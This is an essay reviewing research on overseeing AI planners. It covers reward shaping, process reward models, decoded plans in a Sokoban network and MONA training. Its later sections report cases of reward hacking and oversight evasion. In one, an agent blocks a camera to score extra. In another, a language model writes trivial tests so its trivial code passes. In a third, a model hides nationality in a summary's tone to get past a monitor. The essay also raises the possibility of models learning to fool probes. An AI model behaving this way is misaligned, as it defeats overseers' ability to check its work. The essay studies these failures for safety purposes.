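The potential must also depend only on the state and stay fixed during learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews later work that extends the theorem to potentials that change over time. Each bonus must then use the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent reached it. Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee for the original task doesn't automatically carry over when the potential comes from the agent's own value estimates, because these change as the agent learns.

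### The bonuses in the small tree

The five-simulation tree gives an example of using the agent's own values as the potentials. The network's values for the root, B and B's child are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. If these values stay fixed, there is no discounting, and the agent actually plays the moves from the root to B and then to B's child, the first move earns a bonus of 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 and the second earns 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

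The bonuses add up to 0.3, which is the value of B's child minus the value of the root, because the value of B cancels out. The sum would still be 0.3 if the network had rated B at 0.9 (bonuses of +0.8 and −0.5) or at −0.6 (bonuses of −0.7 and +1.0).

The game continues after both paths, and the final state has a potential of zero. The bonuses therefore only seem to favour B over A if the sum stops at A's child, where it is −0.7.

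| Path | First move | Second move | Rest of the game | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Through A | +0.1 | −0.8 | +0.6 | −0.1 |

The agent's bonuses over the rest of the game add up to −0.1 whether the game lasts one more move or fifty, so only the result of the game can make one path better than the other. An overseer could grade every move this way without expressing a preference between the paths.

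A designer could prevent the cancellation by rewarding the agent for the value of each position instead of the change in value, but this would change the agent's goal in a way the overseer did not choose. An agent that received 0.9 for every move it spent in a position worth 0.9 would receive 9 in total by delaying a win for ten moves, while the win gives only 1. Rewarding the agent for playing the move the search visited most would add little, because AlphaZero's training already teaches the network to imitate the visit counts.

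### Faster learning towards the same goal

Bonuses based on the agent's own values can still speed up learning. Klassen notes that if the potentials equalled the true optimal values, every state in the shaped task would have an optimal value of zero, which would make learning easy. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard learning algorithms, adding the bonuses produces the same updates as changing the agent's initial values.

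*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current value estimates, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. For agents that store their values in a table, the paper proves that learning converges when η is small enough, and that the bonuses end up shifting the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

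They also tested the method with neural networks on 40 Atari games. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in 6. This comparison favors the method because they tried six non-zero settings of η and reported the best one for each game. The best overall setting was about 2, but with a discount factor of 0.99, their proof only covers settings up to about 0.005. The experiments are good evidence for faster learning, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the best action stays the same at such high settings.

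The shaping theorem also concerns optimal policies, which real networks rarely reach. Bahrpeyma cites an experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well deep networks learned, although in theory it should make no difference. Grades based on the agent's own values could therefore change how a real agent behaves. They still wouldn't steer it towards what the overseer wants, such as protecting the flower bed, because, as Bahrpeyma observes, such methods reuse what the agent has already learned and add no outside information.

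### Finding the move where a plan went wrong

A defender of search scores can reply that changes in value show where a plan went wrong, while grading by the game's result gives every move the same grade. On the path through A, the values are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.6, so an overseer would look first at the second move. Chess websites similarly flag blunders from sudden drops in an engine's evaluation. Human trainers may also respond to changes in performance. Bahrpeyma describes research by MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) which found that people tend to reward an agent for improving on its current level rather than for its absolute performance.

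This is an advantage over grading the result alone, but a drop in value can have two causes. The second move may have been a mistake, or the position at A may already have been bad and overrated by the network at 0.2. An overseer can't tell which from the small tree, because the search examined only one of A's children, and would need to search the others too. If they all came out near −0.6, the mistake was choosing A, not the second move.

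The sceptic's main point also holds, because the estimated value need not drop when a plan reaches a good result by unacceptable means. The value estimate would rise steadily as the robot crossed the flower bed.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Process supervision of language models often relies on outcomes too. A process reward model learns to score the steps of written reasoning. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a widely used way to label the steps it learns from. A researcher has a language model finish a partial solution several times, and the label is the fraction of attempts that reach the correct answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the label is 0.75. This is a value estimate, much like one from the playouts in early versions of AlphaGo. If these labels count as process supervision, AlphaZero's values seem to qualify too.

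The sceptic can answer that neither should count, and some evidence supports this. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares process reward models trained on three kinds of labels: sampled continuations, a language model's judgments, and human judgments. The model trained on sampled continuations was the best at picking an answer from eight candidates. But it was the worst on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, even though it had the most training data. The model trained on human labels had the least data, and it was the worst at picking answers but the best on ProcessBench.

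The human labels came from a separate dataset, so the comparison is imperfect. The difference still makes sense, because a solver can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also distinguishes reward models that estimate the chance of eventual success from those that judge whether a step is correct. Search values estimate eventual success, so they are likely to be better for choosing between plans than for finding faulty steps. The defender has shown that people use the label "process supervision" loosely in practice, but not that an overseer can use a value estimate to judge whether a step was sound.

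### A separate judgment in the same tree

The sceptical argument applies to scores that come from the agent's own learning. An overseer could instead train a second network on human judgments and use it in the same tree. People would look at a sample of steps and mark how objectionable each one was, regardless of whether the plan succeeded. The network would learn to predict these marks as costs. During the search, it would assign a cost to each imagined step, and the search would add up the costs along each path, as MuZero does with predicted rewards. Each edge would then store a mean cost C alongside its mean value Q, and the agent would choose the action with the highest score:

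Q − λC

The weight λ sets how much the human judgments count. Multi-objective reinforcement learning already uses separate rewards for separate objectives, as Mannion, Devlin and colleagues explain in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. But nobody seems to have published a test of a human-trained cost in a search tree like AlphaZero's.

In the small tree, a penalty of 0.7 on the move to B alone would work like the grader's penalty on B described earlier, and the agent would switch to A once λ rose above about 0.86. Unlike the bonuses based on the agent's own values, this penalty doesn't cancel out later in the game. The agent incurs it only by going through B, so the penalty can change which policy is best.

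Turning the human judgments into a potential-based bonus would remove this effect. If people rated positions and the agent earned only the changes in their ratings, the ratings would cancel just as the agent's own values did, because the theorem holds whoever supplies the potential. A bonus that is guaranteed not to change the best policy therefore can't add an overseer's preference. Designers who want to add one must give up that guarantee and use a bonus that can go wrong, as the reward for the bicycle did.

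A search tree can incorporate an overseer's preferences through a separate cost function, but people still have to supply those preferences. The search applies their judgments to states they have never seen. It may also find steps to which the cost network wrongly assigns a low cost, the weakness that Byrnes identified in learned costs.

In MuZero, the second network would have the same problem as LeCun's guardrail costs if the latent states left out the flowers. Engineers could train the cost prediction together with the rewards, values and policies, so that leaving out the flowers would increase the loss.

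The human marks also have to be independent of the result. If people give one of AlphaZero's strange king moves a low mark only after seeing the program lose, the second network will learn to predict results, which the value estimate already does.

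## The case for grading plans found inside the network

A grader network trained on human judgments needs steps to grade, and in AlphaZero these would come from the search tree. Many agents choose actions without a search tree, but training may have produced a plan in their networks' activations. If researchers could find that plan and translate it into moves, the grader could grade the moves as it would grade nodes in a tree. The fullest evidence for such plans comes from one puzzle game and one family of networks.

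### Sokoban and a network without a search tree

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box in a narrow corridor can cut the player off from the rest of the level. A mistake can also earn a point at first, such as when the player pushes a box onto the nearest target but another box could only have gone to that target. A good player therefore needs to work out much of the solution before the first push.

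Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC to play the game. DRC stands for "deep repeated ConvLSTM", and a ConvLSTM is a layer with a grid-shaped memory that it carries from one moment to the next. The version that later researchers studied most has three such layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network makes three passes through all three layers, and each pass is called a tick. Its training was model-free, meaning it learned from rewards alone, without being given the rules, a component for predicting future states, or a search procedure.

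After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of the test levels. An agent that simulates possible futures solved 84%, and a network whose structure imitates a search tree solved 57%.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects on behaviour. A planner should handle unfamiliar situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to think. To test the effect of time, they made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A planner would be expected to improve in this way, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might do the same. The test also doesn't show any intermediate steps that a grader could assess.

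### Reading the plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They guessed that a network with a board-shaped memory would plan one square at a time, and chose two concepts to look for at each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

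Each concept has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign it only after the level ended.

They then trained linear probes to predict the labels. A probe takes the 32 numbers g at one square, computes a score w · g for each of the five labels, and picks the label with the highest score. It has only 160 weights, too few to work out much of a plan by itself. For comparison, they trained other probes on the board instead of the network's activations.

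Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which gives each label equal weight and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In all three layers, probes on the network's activations scored far higher than probes on the board. Adding the neighbouring squares to the activation probes' input barely helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

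Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC network and tested similar probes on hard levels. The probes had F1 scores of 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The researchers left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming. An overseer would care about those steps too, because an early push can make a level impossible to solve.

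The labels usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until they met, and several routes often developed at once. In one level, the first route took a box down through a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route around the corridor replaced it. In another level, two boxes initially had routes to the same target. One box could reach only that target, and the network rerouted the other.

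These examples look like a planner rejecting bad ideas, but the researchers selected them from levels they had designed to make plans easy to see. They show that the network can revise a route for what looks like a good reason, but not how often it does so. The decoded plans also contained errors, such as missing arrows, with more errors in the agent's route than in the boxes' routes.

### Editing the plan to change the action

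To test whether the network uses the plan that the probes read, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent would normally solve by the short route. They then edited the network's memory while it played. On the squares of the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never", and at the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction they wanted:

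g′ = g + w

An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The routes were for the agent in half of the 400 levels and for a box in the rest. As a control, the researchers made edits of similar size using the weights of untrained probes.

| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
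| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes clearly work better than the controls, so the decoded plan affects what the agent does. But the levels were simple and the long route always led to a solution, so the edits never steered the agent toward anything harmful.

Taufeeque and colleagues made the test harder by editing single moves in 24,000 cases from difficult levels. Their method raises the probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen level α, and changes the activations h no more than it has to:

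h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's weights for that direction. If the score p · h is 4 and α is 30, the edit adds 26 to the score. If the score is above 30, the edit does nothing. The method also sets the scores for the other labels to zero.

Edits to the box plan changed the action as intended in 49.3% of cases, and edits to the agent plan in only 7.1%. Some box edits failed because the push they specified would have trapped a box. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore tried all three alternative directions in each case and counted a success if any worked without an obvious trap. This raised the success rate for box edits to 82.5%. But three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance of success, would produce at least one success in 87% of cases, so most of the improvement could come from having more attempts.

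When the researchers stopped editing a bad plan into the network, it usually formed a better one and followed that instead. This helps its Sokoban scores, but an overseer who corrects one step of a decoded plan can't assume the correction will last.

### What the network does with extra time

The decoded plans also help explain why extra time improves the agent's play. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more ticks, the probes became steadily better at predicting its later moves. They interpret this as the plan getting better, but the score only measures whether the agent later follows the plan, and an agent could follow a bad plan.

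They also examined the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The versions with the most readable plans gained the most from extra time. This correlation is weaker evidence than the edits, since many abilities improve together early in training.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent also gives itself more time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these cycles begin in the first five steps of a level. The plan found by the probes is worse than usual when a cycle begins, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68% at the same point in other levels. During cycles, the plan grows by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 otherwise.

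Other tests support the idea that this "pacing" buys time for computation. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers then interrupted the agent just as it was about to start a cycle and made it stand still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then took the same path as before for at least 30 steps. Some of the remaining cycles may be accidental.

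Pacing shows what a decoded plan could add to oversight. Someone who saw only the agent's moves would probably mark the circling as wasted effort, and penalising it could take away the time the network uses to avoid permanent mistakes.

### How routes grow and disappear

Probes show what the plan is at each tick, but not how the network computes the next version. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of this computation through the network's weights and found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network's memory has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, each holding one number for every square. In a "box-right" channel, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

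The researchers inspected every channel by hand and identified 59 as path channels, which hold the planned routes of boxes and the agent. Another 16 mark objects on the board or pass the next move to the output. They could not label the remaining 21, about 22% of the total.

The labels were tested by erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step. This reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

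Editing the box channels changed the agent's next move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe. Editing the agent channels changed it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier agent probe. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes giving some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. At least in this network, a grader would therefore do better to read the path channels than to rely on a probe.

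Routes grow through plan extension kernels. A kernel is a small block of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square to compute that square's next value from the values around it. If the box-right channel is active on one square, a forward kernel adds activation to the next square on the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel extends a route backward from a target. Other kernels let a route turn, but their weights are smaller, so routes tend to go straight until something stops them. In effect, the kernels contain part of a model of the game, although nobody trained the network to predict what a push does.

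The same kernels also remove routes that fail. Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and the kernels carry these values back along the route. In one 20 by 20 level, a route growing backward from the target continued straight ahead at a junction, hit a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. The negative values then spread back along the route and weakened it at the junction, which allowed a route in the other direction to grow and lead to the solution. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

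They repeated this test on transitions from 512 levels in which a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive preserved the route in 85.1% of cases in channels for moves far ahead and 48.9% of cases in channels for moves coming up soon. Negative values have other uses in the second group, which may explain its lower figure.

When two routes for the same box compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other, and the one with the stronger activation wins. This matters for a dispute about whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value, partly because they couldn't find a value for each plan. The 2025 paper identifies competing routes and likens the strength of their activations to a value estimate.

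If activation strength is a value, it differs from the reward used in training. The reward includes a small penalty for every step, which should favour short routes. But when the researchers gave the network a 13-square route and a 7-square route, each two squares from completion, it chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares from completion instead, it chose the shorter one. The network seems to select whichever route connects first and most strongly. Short routes usually connect first, so its results look almost the same as if it were minimising steps.

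### What a grader could mark

None of these researchers used the decoded plans to grade the network, but their findings suggest two kinds of step to grade. One is a planned push, such as "push the box on this square to the right". The other is a decision to discard a route, which the grader would judge as right or wrong.

A grader could read a planned push about as easily as a move in AlphaZero's tree. The plan is also much smaller than the trees discussed earlier. It has 128 entries, two labels for each of 64 squares, while the Tug of War agent predicted 3,200 states for each decision. However, the plan changes at every tick, so a grader who wanted to see discarded routes would need to save it three times per move.

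A program could do much of the judging. It can check whether the agent could stand behind the box and whether the square in front of the box is free. It can also run a conventional solver on the position after a push to find out whether the push would make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues' solver took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level. The result wouldn't depend on whether the agent eventually won, so the program could detect a bad push that the agent had planned but not yet made. Discarded routes are harder to judge, because a route that is possible by itself may conflict with the plan for another box.

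The decoded plan also includes the squares the agent plans to visit, which a value estimate leaves out. A map of those squares would show whether the delivery robot's route crossed the flower bed. But researchers read and control this part of the plan least well. The agent probe had an F1 score of 72.3%, and editing single steps of the agent's route rarely worked on hard levels. The evidence is better for a rule about where boxes may go.

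The edits and erasures show that the plan affects the agent's decisions, though not that it determines all of them. These studies don't test whether the plan would stay readable if it were graded during training, since all their networks developed their plans without grading. Rewarding a network for what a probe reads could teach it to produce the rewarded readings while it plans elsewhere in the network.

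### Larger boards and unfamiliar concepts

The method has worked best where planning is easiest to see. A Sokoban plan is a set of movements on a grid, and DRC's memory is a grid of the same shape. The rules are also local, since a push only affects neighbouring squares. Researchers could therefore look for the plan for each square at the matching position in memory. Even in chess, a plan has to allow for an opponent's replies, and there is no obvious place in a network to look for a plan to win someone's trust or delay a decision.

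Size is also a problem within Sokoban. After a small change to its output stage, the 2024 network could play on larger boards, but it failed on simple zigzag levels of 16 by 16 squares or larger, no matter how long it was given to compute. The later study found that the activations fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying some of the weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25 squares. Stronger adjustments could make the plan loop or change chaotically.

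Bush and colleagues also had to choose their two concepts before training any probes, using their knowledge of the game. A grader who relied on such probes would miss any part of the plan that nobody had thought to probe for.

AI systems may be able to help search for concepts. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it formed internal plans, without telling them what Bush and colleagues had found. Over three attempts, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' 11 main findings. They were best at finding concepts to probe and worse at using them to change behaviour, and they missed that the network plans in both directions. Simpler AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings, partly because they chose unsuitable concepts early on.

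This is encouraging, but the agents' underlying models may have learned about the 2025 paper in training, even though the agents had no internet access during the experiment. The two papers also share an author, Stephen Chung. A better test would use a network whose plans nobody has yet decoded.

Even in this well-studied network, labelling a channel doesn't fully explain its activations. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the positions of objects and the future moves of the boxes and the agent. For the box channels, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 66.4%, which they consider a lower bound because their method was simple. They also can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen route. A grader could judge every planned push correctly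 without knowing why the network chose that plan over another.

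## The case for grading proposed actions and leaving the planning unread

An overseer could grade only the action the agent proposes, along with the effects a person can foresee. Nobody would read the planning, whether the agent searches a tree, unrolls a learned model or plans in its activations. A proposed action easily meets two of the four conditions for a gradeable step. A grader can read "push this box left", and the action affects the decision because it is the decision. Judging the action is harder, because the grader has to forecast where it will lead.

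### Two training objectives

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to choose the action that leads to the most total reward, while a MONA agent learns to choose the action with the highest score on the current step. That score includes the overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how much the action will help later.

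| Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises | MONA maximises |
|---|---|
| r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … | rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

Here sᵢ and aᵢ are the state and action at step i, r is the reward, and γ is the discount factor. MONA's score has two parts, the immediate reward rᴵ and the approval rᴬ.

The same grades can have different effects under ordinary training and under MONA. Suppose an overseer's ratings match the values in the five-simulation tree (0.1 at the root, 0.2 at A and 0.5 at B), and the approval bonus for a move is the change in rating. Under ordinary training, these bonuses cancel over a whole game, so the overseer's preference has no effect. A MONA agent counts only the bonus for the present move, +0.4 for B and +0.1 for A, so it learns to play B. It learns this even if the overseer is wrong and B loses, because the defeat at the end of the game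 doesn't count against the move.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way through several actions that only work together. They prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the immediate state and the score for the present step, but not later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

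### Blocking the camera

Their clearest test, Camera Dropbox, involves no language. An agent moves around a 4 by 4 grid containing two boxes, with a hole in one corner. The designers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera at the other end of the hole's row ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. It can earn more by first blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

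Suppose the intended solution takes 6 steps and the trick takes 20. The first returns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the second returns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so ordinary training favours the trick.

To simulate an overseer, Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for a corrected reward that penalises the second box. They set the approval for each action to the value of the resulting state under that policy. In the example, a step towards the intended solution leaves 5 steps to go and a value of 0.95, while a step in the wrong direction leaves 7 steps and a value of 0.93. The MONA agent learns to take the higher-rated step, even if the other step would let it gain more later from an unwatched hole. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, because the first step towards the camera already looks like a slow way to deliver a box.

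Farquhar and colleagues ran ten trials of each method with neural networks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data they released. Heath also trained agents with a learned overseer consisting of one model that predicts intended behaviour and another that predicts cheating.

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
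| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, approval computed from the ideal policy | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with Heath's learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer never cheated, but it also didn't do the task in 88% of cases. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may not have had time to learn to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned overseers are safe.

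The 99.9% figure also depends on an unusually good overseer, since the approval came from a policy that already solved the task. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, the agent often needed a longer horizon, counting rewards over several steps instead of one. The two first steps in the example differ by only 0.02, so a little noise could hide which is better. Longer horizons generally improved performance but made the trick more likely. When the agent had to block the camera with up to three boxes, the harder tricks allowed longer horizons. A designer who doesn't know what tricks are possible can't use this result to choose a safe horizon.

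MONA could also remove the trick after an agent had learned it. When training started from a network that always cheated, MONA produced the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch.

### When outcomes leak into the grade

Step-by-step grades alone don't provide this protection. Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks with two steps each. Both methods used the same grades for each step, but only ordinary training let the reward for the second step influence training on the first step.

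In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first grade measured whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. For a problem about sorting a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training, but its code did better on tests that neither agent had written.

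In the other task, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

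The hidden signal came back when the researchers changed the source of the approval. Instead of asking a grader to judge the summary, they gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, let that copy decide, and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. Approval therefore has to come from forecasting an action's effects, not from observing them.

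An overseer who used AlphaZero's value estimate as the approval would bring back the incentives of ordinary training, because the estimate is learned from results. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest for overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves after the proposed action. But they expect it will often be better to predict how useful the action would be if the agent continued the task, because judging a plan is easier than making one.

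### Labelling imagined behaviour

An overseer may forecast better after seeing a simulation of what could happen. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy et al., 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that collects human judgments of simulated behaviour before the agent acts. A learned model of the environment generates the behaviour, a user labels it, and a reward model learns to predict the labels. An agent then plans to maximise the predicted reward.

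The method chooses which behaviour to show by optimising for four goals:

- high uncertainty in the reward model, where a label is likely to teach it most
- high predicted reward, to expose behaviour that the model wrongly likes
- low predicted reward, to explore unsafe states without entering them
- novelty, to make the examples more varied

The examples with high predicted reward address the weakness that Byrnes identified in learned costs. ReQueST searches in simulation for states that the reward model overrates, so the user can correct the model before the planner exploits its errors.

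Reddy and colleagues report that ReQueST reached at least twice the final performance of methods they adapted from earlier work, and that its reward models still worked when the agent started from unfamiliar states. A later study, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), used ReQueST to train an agent in a 3D environment with about a tenth as many instances of unsafe behaviour as reinforcement learning typically involves. Training could involve almost no unsafe behaviour if people can collect the data for the environment model safely. The study assumes that people can recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states, and it leaves open how the method would work on a real robot.

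ReQueST doesn't limit the agent's horizon, so the agent can still find a long plan that the reward model overrates and no user has seen. Combining it with MONA would require care, because if an overseer watched a simulation of the agent's next fifty actions before grading the first, the agent could earn approval by setting up a result that only looked good. Showing the overseer only the immediate effect is safer. A reply in the discussion of a blog post about MONA recommends this for agents that use computers, so that an overseer who approved a click on the wrong link would see the wrong page open.

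Users also need simulations they can recognise, which rules out MuZero's latent states unless someone can turn them back into pictures.

### Putting approval into AlphaZero's loop

Farquhar and colleagues use approval to train an agent's choice of action, but AlphaZero also searches each time it chooses. Paul Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) suggests how training and search might fit together in a safer system. In AlphaGo Zero, the policy prior and the search improve each other in a loop.

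Christiano proposes the same loop with a different way of improving decisions. In capability amplification, a system calls a weak policy many times to produce a better judgment, for example by breaking a question into parts and answering each one. The policy then learns to give the better judgment directly. If each improvement preserved the policy's good intentions, the loop could produce a powerful system that still had them. Christiano thinks letting a well-intentioned policy think longer might preserve its intentions, but using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not.

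Go offers limited support for the idea. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) observes that people usually judge a Go program on a single scale, without separating its capability from whether it has the right aim. A commenter on Christiano's essay adds that every game of Go eventually has a winner, which keeps the prior from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense than amplification in general.

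An overseer's approval could replace the value estimate in this loop in two ways. The first is to train a network to predict approval and score every leaf with it. The search would still look many moves ahead, but for positions the overseer would like. This wouldn't be MONA, because the search would choose early actions for the approval they make possible later. In Camera Dropbox, it might block the camera to reach states in which the overseer sees nothing wrong.

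The second way is to grade only the actions at the root and train the prior towards those with the highest approval. The search could still supply candidates, but its values would not enter the training target. Suppose an overseer grading the root of the five-simulation tree misses the reply that the search valued at −0.6, and gives A an approval of 0.3 and B an approval of 0.1. The prior would then move towards A, and training would discard what the search had found.

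The agent can still become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each action, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Designers could use the improved agent as the next expert and repeat the process. With exact values, this is policy iteration, a standard way to find an optimal policy. Each round would add foresight, but after enough rounds the agent could be following plans that no person had understood, which is the problem that approval was meant to prevent.

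MIRI, an AI alignment research institute, raises the related objection to Christiano's proposal that a system made of well-intentioned parts need not be well-intentioned, because each part may carry out a piece of an optimisation algorithm without knowing what the whole algorithm is for. Approving actions one at a time has a similar weakness. In their blog post, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede that the actions that look best to people at each step could still add up to a harmful plan.

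### The thinking between proposals

Byrnes, who also wrote the essay with the lidar example, is sceptical of supervision that leaves the thinking between visible steps unread. An agent might think for five hours and then propose an email. Training that rewards the best-scoring proposals also rewards whatever thinking produces them. That could include planning towards subgoals, inventing strategies and predicting what the auditor wants to hear. Byrnes expects a capable agent to develop preferences about the more distant future as well, because predicting an action's consequences helps it predict the grade. Such an agent might behave well in training and then use one approved action to begin a plan of its own.

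The reply is that MONA limits what training rewards and isn't meant to reveal what the agent is thinking. Byrnes accepts that this solves a narrower problem. If an agent gains a little influence through an action nobody notices, and this helps it succeed later, ordinary training will strengthen the behaviour, but training that stops at each proposal will not. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also accept that an agent could have goals that differ from its reward and choose an action that commits its later selves to those goals. They think this is less likely than Byrnes does, and none of the MONA experiments tests it.

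The disagreement matters less for a planner whose search has an explicit objective. Engineers can limit AlphaZero's search to one move ahead or remove it. They can't do the same with the Sokoban network DRC, which has no separate search to shorten. Training such a network with MONA would remove the reward for long plans, but the network might still plan internally if doing so helped it predict the overseer's approval.

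### A queen sacrifice

Suppose a chess program proposes to give up its queen for a win that becomes clear ten moves later. An overseer who sees only the lost queen might grade the sacrifice −0.8 and a quiet alternative +0.1. A MONA agent trained on these grades would learn to play the quiet move. To avoid this, the overseer has to look ahead or trust the program.

Looking ahead is practical if the opponent has only one sensible reply each turn, because the overseer has a single line to play through. With two sensible replies at each of ten turns, there are 1,024 lines. The program could supply them, along with its answer to each reply, but the overseer would then be inspecting a search tree, which grading only the action was supposed to avoid. A short explanation would take less time to check. Farquhar and colleagues allow agents to explain their actions before receiving a grade, but warn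 that this makes it easier to mislead the overseer within a single step.

Trusting the program means using its own value estimate, such as +0.9, as the approval. This does little harm in chess, where winning is exactly what the designers want. In Camera Dropbox, the same approach would approve blocking the camera, because an agent trained on the faulty reward would correctly predict a high return.

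A compromise is to lengthen the horizon to ten moves and have the overseer grade the position at the end. The overseer would then see the winning position, and the agent could learn the sacrifice, but it could also learn any trick that takes ten moves or fewer. A longer horizon can also make performance worse. Farquhar and colleagues construct a task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

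If the overseer does none of these things, the grades effectively rule out the sacrifice and the program gives up the win. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. Their example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. They say MONA would find it difficult or impossible to produce such a move. In theory, MONA can find an optimal policy if the approval is perfect, but in chess that would require an overseer who already knew the true value of every position.

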